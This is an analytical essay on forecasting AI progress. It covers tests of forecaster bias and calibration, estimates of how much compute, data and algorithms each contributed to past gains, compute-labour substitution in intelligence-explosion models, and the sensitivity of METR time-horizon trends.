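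### Telling a prior from a bias

Calibration is the most familiar test. Someone who publishes ten 90% intervals should miss about once. If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster will miss three or more about 7% of the time, compared with about 83% for someone whose intervals capture only 60% of outcomes. But AI questions are not independent, since one year of fast progress can push many outcomes out of range together, and Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts to check. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts in a 2016 survey did well, with only one miss in their 90% intervals. Good calibration shows that a forecaster's confidence is about right, but their account could still be wrong. Poor calibration doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a motive or just a neglected rival account.

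We can check whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent without waiting to see which forecasts come true. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may be reasonable, because automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. The effect of wording is harder to defend, because it can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, and no prior about compute or algorithms explains that shift.

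The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows a similar check. The experts' median forecast was that the longest task AI models complete with 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a 2.3-fold increase. Reaching eight hours would take another 2.4-fold increase, which they didn't expect until 2030. The public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 but not eight until 2037. These are group medians, so it's possible that no one gave both answers, and someone who expects a sharp slowdown could give both without contradiction. The check identifies what a forecaster has to explain, but a forecaster whose answers are consistent can still be wrong.

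Forecasts that depend on a named driver test the dispute between A and B more directly. Suppose forecaster E accepts A's equation but adds 4.5 points to every forecast out of enthusiasm. For a year of halved compute growth, E predicts 13.5 points, exactly as B does. But for a normal year E predicts 19.5, which is already inconsistent with the record, so asking about both years exposes E's bias. It wouldn't expose a bias about one driver, since a chip company employee who overrates compute because of their job would give the same answers as A. Forecasters may also imagine different reasons for a slowdown, such as a recession or an export ban, and adjust their forecasts for those.

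A and B can also agree in advance on what would count as evidence. If both accept that noise is 2 points and that the compute figures are sound, a gain of 13.5 points in the slowdown year must multiply both forecasters' odds on B's account by 12.6. If A then doesn't update, A's prior can't justify it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases come from a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's present beliefs. A could check for this by asking what objections A would have raised to the same compute figures if the index had risen by only 9 points. Objecting differently in the two cases doesn't prove bias if the difference follows from doubts that A already had about the figures. If A and B can't agree in advance, the exercise only identifies the side question on which they disagree.

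Under the martingale rule, a forecaster's expected future probability must equal their current one, so a forecaster who plans to learn from one result and explain away the other breaks the rule. Suppose A, at 80%, would go up to 96% after a gain below 11.25 points but stay at 80% after a larger one. A thinks a gain below 11.25 points is 72% likely, so A's expected future probability is about 92%. To be consistent, A must drop to 37% after the larger gain, which brings the average back to 80%.

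This rule applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians, and many AI forecasts are median dates. Someone who gives 60% to 2030 and 40% to 2050 has a median of 2030. If they will find out tomorrow which date is right, their new median will be either 2030 or 2050, and the average weighted by those probabilities is 2038. They can rationally expect their median to rise by eight years on average, so a run of revisions in one direction isn't enough to show bias.

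### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale rule into a test that needs only a person's successive probabilities for a claim. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The reason is a line of algebra. For a step from pₜ to pₜ₊₁,

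movement − reduction = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

Under the martingale rule, the second bracket averages zero whatever the current forecast is, so the whole expression averages zero too. This means that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something.

Take a forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, and then to 100% when the claim turns out to be true:

movement = 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.61

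reduction = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25

The movement is more than twice the reduction, but a perfect Bayesian could still have produced this sequence, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose the first piece of evidence moves the forecast from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. From 80%, the second piece moves it to 100% with probability 2/3 or to 40% with probability 1/3. From 40%, the third moves it to 100% with probability 2/5 or to 0% with probability 3/5. Each forecast equals the expected value of the next one. The paths that go to 20% first mirror these, so each row of the table covers a pair of paths.

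| Path, or its mirror image | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 80%, 100% | 2/3 | 0.13 |
| 50%, 80%, 40%, 0% | 1/5 | 0.41 |
| 50%, 80%, 40%, 100% | 2/15 | 0.61 |

The average movement is 0.25, as the theorem requires, and a movement of 0.61 occurs about 13% of the time without bias. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% and ends up certain has at most a 5% chance of movement above 2.69, whatever the evidence. Their numerical work suggests that the real limit is near 1.31. A single sequence has no corresponding lower limit, because a Bayesian can reach certainty through many tiny steps.

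The practical version of the test averages the difference over many steps and questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and resolves contributes 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes about twelve such questions, or about 33 if they start at 10%. They far exceeded that minimum with forecasts by over 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Random reporting errors also add movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to people's expectations about their own wages and found that movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty.

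Forecasts that move too much suggest that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while forecasts that move too little suggest that they underreact or favour what they already believe. The same people may do both. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence in a laboratory experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters with this habit would change their forecasts too much after weak evidence, such as a new model, and too little after strong evidence, such as a year in which progress clearly slowed.

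The test fails in some of the cases that matter most to the dispute between A and B. It can't detect errors in a step that starts from exactly 50%, and it can't detect when people ignore evidence. A forecaster who stays at 80% for ten years shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, and passes. A would be right to stay at 80% if those years had the old proportions, but a dogmatist who ignored ten slowdown years would pass too. The test can't assess forecasters who publish only an expected date, with no range around it, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, some kind of evidence would make that sequence likely for a Bayesian.

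## What the evidence says about compute, data and algorithms

A forecaster can reasonably stay at 80% for ten years only if the evidence doesn't already favour a different division of credit among compute, data and algorithms. Some researchers look for such evidence by fitting equations to the AI models that companies and universities have built. Others train small models of their own and change one factor at a time. These experiments avoid a problem with the historical record, where the factors tended to change together, but the models are far smaller than the ones people want to forecast.

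### Dividing the credit for past gains

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided the credit for progress in recognising images. Their data cover more than a hundred models that sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Leaving out noise, their equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. C is effective compute, which rises with the logarithm of training compute and with the calendar year. D is effective data, which rises with the logarithm of the number of training images and also with the year. The year stands in for algorithms. Because the two parts multiply, extra compute does little for a model that has seen too few images.

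In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the year had a clear effect on the compute term but no detectable effect on the data term, so new algorithms mostly helped developers get more out of their compute. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

When drivers multiply each other's effects, the contribution of each depends on how much of the others is already present. Suppose more compute alone would raise a score by 4 points, more data alone by 3, and both together by 10. If we count compute first, we credit it with 4 points and data with the other 6. If we count data first, we credit it with 3 points and compute with 7. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a driver's contribution over every possible order. Compute's share is (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 points and data's is (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5.

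Erdil and Besiroglu did the same with three drivers and six possible orders. The table gives each driver's share of the improvement from AlexNet, which set the record in 2012, to four later models. The first two of these were trained on no more data than AlexNet.

| Later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
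| BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |

Ho and colleagues, who adapted the method to language in 2024, summarize the vision results as attributing 25% to 70% of progress to algorithms, 30% to 55% to compute and 10% to 30% to data. By this summary, everything except compute accounts for 45% to 70% of progress in image recognition, so forecaster A's estimate of 20% is too low and forecaster B's estimate of 80% is too high.

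Shapley shares describe a past gain and can mislead anyone who uses them to forecast. In the small example, compute's share is 5.5 points, but a developer who adds compute gains 4 points without the data and 7 if they already have it.

The shares also depend on a prior. With so few models, the effect of having more images was hard to estimate. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the equation to simulated datasets without a prior, the estimated effect was unrealistic in about 5% of them. They therefore gave every parameter in the equation a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and chose its width by testing how well the equation predicted models left out of the fit. This is sensible, but someone with a different prior about the effect of data could get somewhat different shares from the same models.

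The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance level an analyst chooses. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that such estimates can vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but it might need an enormous amount to match today's best models, so an analyst who chooses a hard target credits nearly all the progress to the newer algorithm.

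### How fast software has improved

Researchers usually report software progress in language models as a rate. Ho and colleagues (2024) used over 200 tests of how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold drop each year.

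The central estimate of this halving time hardly changed between the preprint and the version presented at NeurIPS, but the uncertainty grew. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider despite the lower confidence level and corresponds to a yearly reduction of about 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, their estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or 4.3 powers of ten, while training compute grew by about seven powers of ten. Measured in powers of ten, algorithms account for 38% of the combined gain and compute for 62%.

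The 2025 study that placed models on a common capability scale used a more direct method. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of a model's software. They took k from their comparison within LLaMA families and used it to work out b for every other model. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Matching that rise with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. They then tried other methods on similar data.

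| How the effect of compute enters the calculation | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| From LLaMA families | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| From all models, ignoring their dates | 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold |
| From all models, together with their release dates | 20-fold (95% interval 7 to 40) |
| Not at all: direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10-fold (median; range 2 to 400) |

The second row is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so an analyst who ignores dates attributes some of the effect of software to compute. The third row includes dates, but these are collinear with compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The first row avoids both problems, but its result varies by model family. LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold yearly fall and LLaMA 3.1 a 20-fold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed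 so much.

Anson Ho's February 2026 review of this literature for Epoch AI includes a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, who looked at how quickly later models reach a capability that an earlier one had. Scher's median was 16-fold a year and his overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a trailing developer can learn from the leader's published methods and even train on the leader's outputs.

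Ho also compares two individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. From this improvement, he calculates software progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Based on all the evidence, and including the training that follows a model's initial training on text, he guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this guess could easily change.

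Parker Whitfill objected that the 2024 estimate assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any one date, so differences between laboratories can look like progress over time. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Grok 4 and GPT-5, released a month apart, are an extreme case. On one estimate, GPT-5 needed a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. If that fivefold difference were all progress made during the month, the equivalent annual gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Much of the difference may instead be between OpenAI's software and xAI's.

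According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's correction means the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. If that refers to the exponential rate, an estimated 3-fold yearly gain could be as little as 1.13-fold. The bias can also make the estimate too low, so the objection widens the range of possible rates in both directions.

A's and B's accounts convert to the same unit. A attributes 3 points a year to everything other than compute. At 20 points per power of ten of compute, that equals 3/20 = 0.15 powers of ten, so A is in effect claiming that software progress is 1.4-fold a year. B attributes 12 points a year to everything else, at 5 points per power of ten, which equals 12/5 = 2.4 powers of ten, or about 250-fold a year. The next table starts from some published figures and works backwards, keeping the total at 15 points and compute growth at 0.6 powers of ten a year.

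| Software progress per year | Points from compute | Points from everything else | Gain if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (A) | 12.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2-fold | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| 10-fold | 5.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| 50-fold | 3.9 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| 250-fold (B) | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.5 |

Both accounts fall outside Ho's 80% interval but remain possible, because the interval leaves out a fifth of the probability, and an estimate corrected as Whitfill suggests could fall below even A's. But a forecaster who accepts Ho's judgement should expect a gain of roughly 10 to 13 points in a year when compute growth is halved. B's account is harder to defend than its 80% share suggests, because it implies that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 250 every year. Ho and colleagues found factors of 300 and 400 in their direct comparisons,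 but only in two narrow bands of capability with nine models or fewer in each.

The last column assumes that software would improve at the same speed if compute growth slowed. Experiments give some reason to doubt that.

### Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

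Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which determines how each unit in the network responds to its input, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the network adjusts during training, improved it by less than 5%. One of the largest gains, a factor of 1.87, came from replacing an older method of adjusting the network with a version of Adam, now the standard method.

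The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four newer components predicts a 3.43-fold improvement, but a Transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none of them. Gundlach's team compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which may then run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. The test therefore exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. Even after adding estimates from other papers for inventions they had not tested, the team could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

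Gundlach's team then looked for gains that depend on scale. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, researchers mostly used LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The team trained both designs at many sizes. The LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor prediction error of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a better error of 4.4.

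In their fitted curves, the Transformer's error, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to compute raised to the power −0.067. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, its compute advantage grows by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

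From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ operations there are eight such steps, which together multiply the advantage by roughly 1,300, from about 6 to about 8,000. Gundlach's team combined this with their other results and estimated that modern models trained with 2 × 10²³ operations are 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. Measured in powers of ten, 91% of that gain comes from replacing the LSTM and from correcting a widely used rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. The correction came in 2022, after researchers found that the old rule led to models that were too big and trained on too little text.

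The estimated gain from 2012 to 2023 is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, which explains most of the 22,000-fold gain with very few inventions. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and never changed the design again would have kept recording "algorithmic progress" relative to the LSTM just by training larger models.

The measured speed of such progress depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. Gundlach's team consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the network for each word. They assume it doubles efficiency at any size. Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they stay twice as efficient. Both comparisons are correct, but a careless forecaster might extend the 63% growth rate into the future.

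The weakest part of the argument is the extrapolation. None of the experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ operations, so the conclusion about 10²³ extends the curves by five powers of ten. A sensitivity check shows how much the result depends on the slopes of the curves. It starts from a central estimate of 3,360-fold for 2023 instead of 6,930-fold. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still passed through the measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent many more years learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

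The historical data neither confirm nor contradict the result. In 2024 Ho and colleagues compared about 90 equations, some of which let the effect of scale differ between designs or change over time. Those equations predicted held-out models about as well as their preferred one, which assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale. In 2025 Ho and colleagues could not test this assumption because they had too few models at very different scales.

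If Gundlach's team are right, halving the growth of compute would also slow progress from algorithms. If 90% of the points that A and B credit to factors other than compute depend on scale in this way, and so halve when compute growth halves, A's forecast for the slowdown year falls from 9 points to 6 + 3 × 0.55 = 7.7, and B's falls from 13.5 to 1.5 + 12 × 0.55 = 8.1. Their forecasts would then be less than half a point apart, though they would still disagree just as much about what drove past progress. If only half of those points depend on scale, A expects 8.3 and B expects 10.5.

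B can reasonably reject the 90% figure because the experiments covered only model design and training methods. They left out better data, which may account for much of the rest.

### Better data or better models

Epoch AI's review credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data is the main source of software progress. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now filter their text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add large amounts of synthetic data, which is text that other AI models write for training. They also spend a great deal on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars by August 2025.

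Ho also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If software progress were 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. It handles attention (how the network relates words to one another) differently and uses a mixture of experts, but the two designs are similar enough that a million-fold gain from design alone seems unlikely.

The clearest evidence that better training material can save so much compute comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger BERT's abilities and needed about 3% of the compute. But analysts usually count only the small model's compute, and much of the saving would disappear if they also counted the compute used to produce the larger model. The same is true of synthetic data, because someone has to train and run the model that writes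 it. Part of the dispute over compute and data is therefore about which compute to count, and A can fairly credit compute with some of the gains that C credits to data.

Distillation also can't explain everything. In 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main analysis and still got an estimate of 6-fold a year. Including those models lowered the estimate to about 5-fold.

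To separate the effects of data and models directly, a researcher has to test old models with new data and new models with old data. Ho and colleagues describe a similar test of computers and programs that solve logic puzzles. Modern programs on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers, so faster machines and better programs had evidently helped about equally.

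A 2026 experiment applied the same idea to language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They used every recipe to train models on every collection, then scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

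Measured in powers of ten, data accounts for about 66% of the combined effect of data and model changes, and model changes account for 34%. Of the 12 points that come from everything except compute, forecaster C attributed 10 (83%) to data and forecaster D attributed 2 (17%). The experiment's result is closer to C's estimate. If the same proportions held for all of AI, data would account for about 7.9 of the 12 points.

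The experiment supports C's division of credit better than it supports C's forecast. C expected progress to slow if the supply of good training data grew more slowly. But most of the newer collections are better selections from the same archive of web pages, so the improvement came from better filtering. A forecaster who counts a filter as an algorithm could credit much of the 12-fold gain to algorithms, which would favor D's view. The practical question is how much more anyone can gain by selecting from a fixed stock of text, and we can't answer it with an experiment on past collections.

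Which data is better also depends on the test. In the experiment, models trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older and smaller OpenWebText. This probably reflects the use of English multiple-choice questions more than the quality of the Pile. Someone who scored the same models on programming might have ranked the collections differently.

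*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison of text collections at a larger scale, 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. The researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own new collection. Most of the common web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Data clearly still matters at that scale, but a developer who switched from one ordinary collection to another would have gained much less than the 12-fold figure suggests.

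The experiments on model design and the one that crossed recipes with text both show that, at small scale, changes to the Transformer since its invention have brought modest gains, and that gains overlap. Multiplying the separately measured savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, which overstates the total by a factor of three. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 recipe and text together saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

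This total is far below the estimates from the historical record, since 3-fold a year compounds to 729-fold over six years and 10-fold a year to a million-fold. Taken at face value, 1.57-fold a year is close to the 1.4-fold implied by A's account and far from B's 250-fold. A could fairly cite this against B, as long as A also mentions the experiment's limits. It did not include synthetic data, private data or any training after the first stage, and its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations. The largest models in the 2025 data of Ho and colleagues used more than 10²⁶, over ten million times as many.

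### Frontier scale and later training

Small-scale tests could overstate or understate how much a change helps large models. Careful selection of text may matter most for small models, which have little capacity for anything useless. A large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm, and may do worse if heavy filtering leaves so little that it has to read the same pages many times. Changes to the model may matter more at the frontier, because many of them keep large training runs from breaking down or make them fit on thousands of chips, and tests with small models don't measure those benefits. Other changes don't carry over to large models. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

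Post-training is the larger gap, because most of the historical estimates capture it only partly. It includes everything a developer does to a model after the initial training on text, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. In that process, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some mathematics and science tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, and individual post-training methods were usually equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase. Anthropic has put the yearly improvement at 3-fold, but calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

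Forecasters can fit these gains into any account. Reinforcement learning is a new method, which fits D. It needs large collections of problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on these, which fits C. It also uses a growing amount of compute, which would support A. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much of its effect comes from the method, the data or the compute. The disagreement between A and B is therefore widest for the years that matter most to a forecast, those since late 2024, when reasoning models became the most capable models.

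An experiment could narrow the disagreement by varying all three drivers together. A research group would train a model for each of the eight combinations of an old or new recipe, an old or new collection of text, and a low or high compute budget. It would then give all eight models the same post-training and test them on easy and difficult problems. The group could calculate Shapley shares from the measured scores instead of from a fitted equation. It would also learn how much each driver helps when the others stay fixed, which A and B need to know to forecast a year of slower compute growth. Adding a second version of the post-training would double the number of runs to sixteen and show whether its benefit depends on the size of the model.

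A more limited test could check Gundlach's extrapolation. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM continues to grow by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, it should be a little over 200-fold for a Transformer trained with 10¹⁹ operations. An LSTM would then need about 2 × 10²¹ operations to match that Transformer, which is within the range researchers have already used to compare text collections. If an LSTM matched it with a tenth of that compute, most of the gains Gundlach's team attribute to scale would be in doubt, and B would have a better reason to expect progress to continue when compute growth slows.

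## How the choice of model changes forecasts from the same data

A and B disagree about two numbers but use the same equation, which adds the contribution of compute to the contribution of everything else. Other forecasters disagree about the equation itself. This can matter just as much, because several equations may fit past data about equally well and still give very different forecasts.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

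One such dispute concerns a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI models doing AI research find better algorithms. Those algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which then find further improvements. Sceptics object that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

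The dispute depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, written ε here. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm minimizing its costs will use about ε% more compute per employee. When ε is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When ε is below 1, they are complements, and at zero the firm needs them in fixed proportions, like buses and bus drivers.

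Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort. If K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute, then

effort = [γK^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−γ)L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Suppose γ is one half, compute stays at 1, and AI researchers make labour far more plentiful.

| Research labour | Effort if ε = 0.5 | Effort if ε = 2 |
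|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

With complements, effort can never rise above 2, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu estimated ε from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. In the baseline specification, the estimate is 2.58, which makes the two inputs, compute and labour, strong substitutes.

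The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run. Testing a new idea realistically takes more compute as the largest models grow, so this number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution is now −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this specification experiments and labour are nearly perfect complements.

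An invented example shows how one history can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a firm buys eight times as much compute per employee. The baseline formula gives ε = ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. But suppose frontier training runs also became eight times as large. Each near-frontier experiment then costs four times as much, and the firm still runs the same number per employee, so ε = 0. In both readings the firm spends more of its budget on compute, either because compute became cheaper and the firm chose to use much more of it, or because experiments became more expensive and labour can't replace them.

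Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, Q, improves at a rate proportional to Q^φ × effort^λ. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the ease of further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI models can do the research, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1 if ε is above 1, and φ > 1 if ε is below 1. They consider φ > 1 fairly implausible because even a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7, for example, an explosion occurs under the first estimate of ε but not under the second.

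Statistical noise can't explain the gap between the estimates. Even with the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report for each, the 95% ranges don't overlap (about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7). Both specifications have serious weaknesses, which makes it hard to choose between them. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The second specification depends on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each firm's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

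The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how the data are handled. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. A forecaster who cites 2.58 as a measured fact about AI research is relying on choices that the data barely support.

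In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a different specification, in which research consists of many tasks and AI models can do a growing share of them. The tasks are complements, but an explosion is still possible because the share that only people can do keeps shrinking. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this figure as a probability. Learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning how fast AI models become more efficient would remove 45%. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need, so his results don't answer the sceptics.

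### Where the trend line starts

Forecasters can disagree almost as much when they only extend a trend line. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. A table METR published in January gives different doubling times for the 50% horizon depending on the trend's start date.

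Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach it.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | late 2027 |

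These inputs are not strictly comparable. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The 12-hour figure includes the correction, but the doubling times don't, so they are probably a little too short. The trend from 2019 also combines old and new measurements, because METR didn't retest models from before 2023 on its new tasks.

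The choice of start date depends partly on what a forecaster thinks is causing the trend. Tadepalli uses the trend since 2023 because it covers the years when people have applied frontier AI models to research. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Someone who accepts that argument would use the fast trend for the near future and a slower one after that.

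METR (2026) has also examined how its statistical choices affect the horizons themselves. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, relating task length to the probability of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve gives almost no chance of failure on very short tasks, so if a model does fail a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task. When METR raised Opus 4.6's scores on tasks under 15 minutes to perfect, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

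Other reasonable choices also lower the figure. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and adjusting for errors in the human completion times reduces it to 7 hours 38 minutes. Doing both reduces it to 5 hours 20 minutes, although METR stresses that the adjustment for errors is very uncertain. METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any of these choices. The collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

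Starting from a lower time horizon would delay the forecasts less than choosing a slower trend. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours adds 1.2 doublings, which take three to eight months, while choosing the 2019 trend over the 2024 trend adds more than two years. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

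Doubling times are more sensitive to the tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with its January release, mainly because METR added, removed and revised tasks. Doublings also may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from this easier range. If so, forecasters who extend that growth rate would overestimate future progress.

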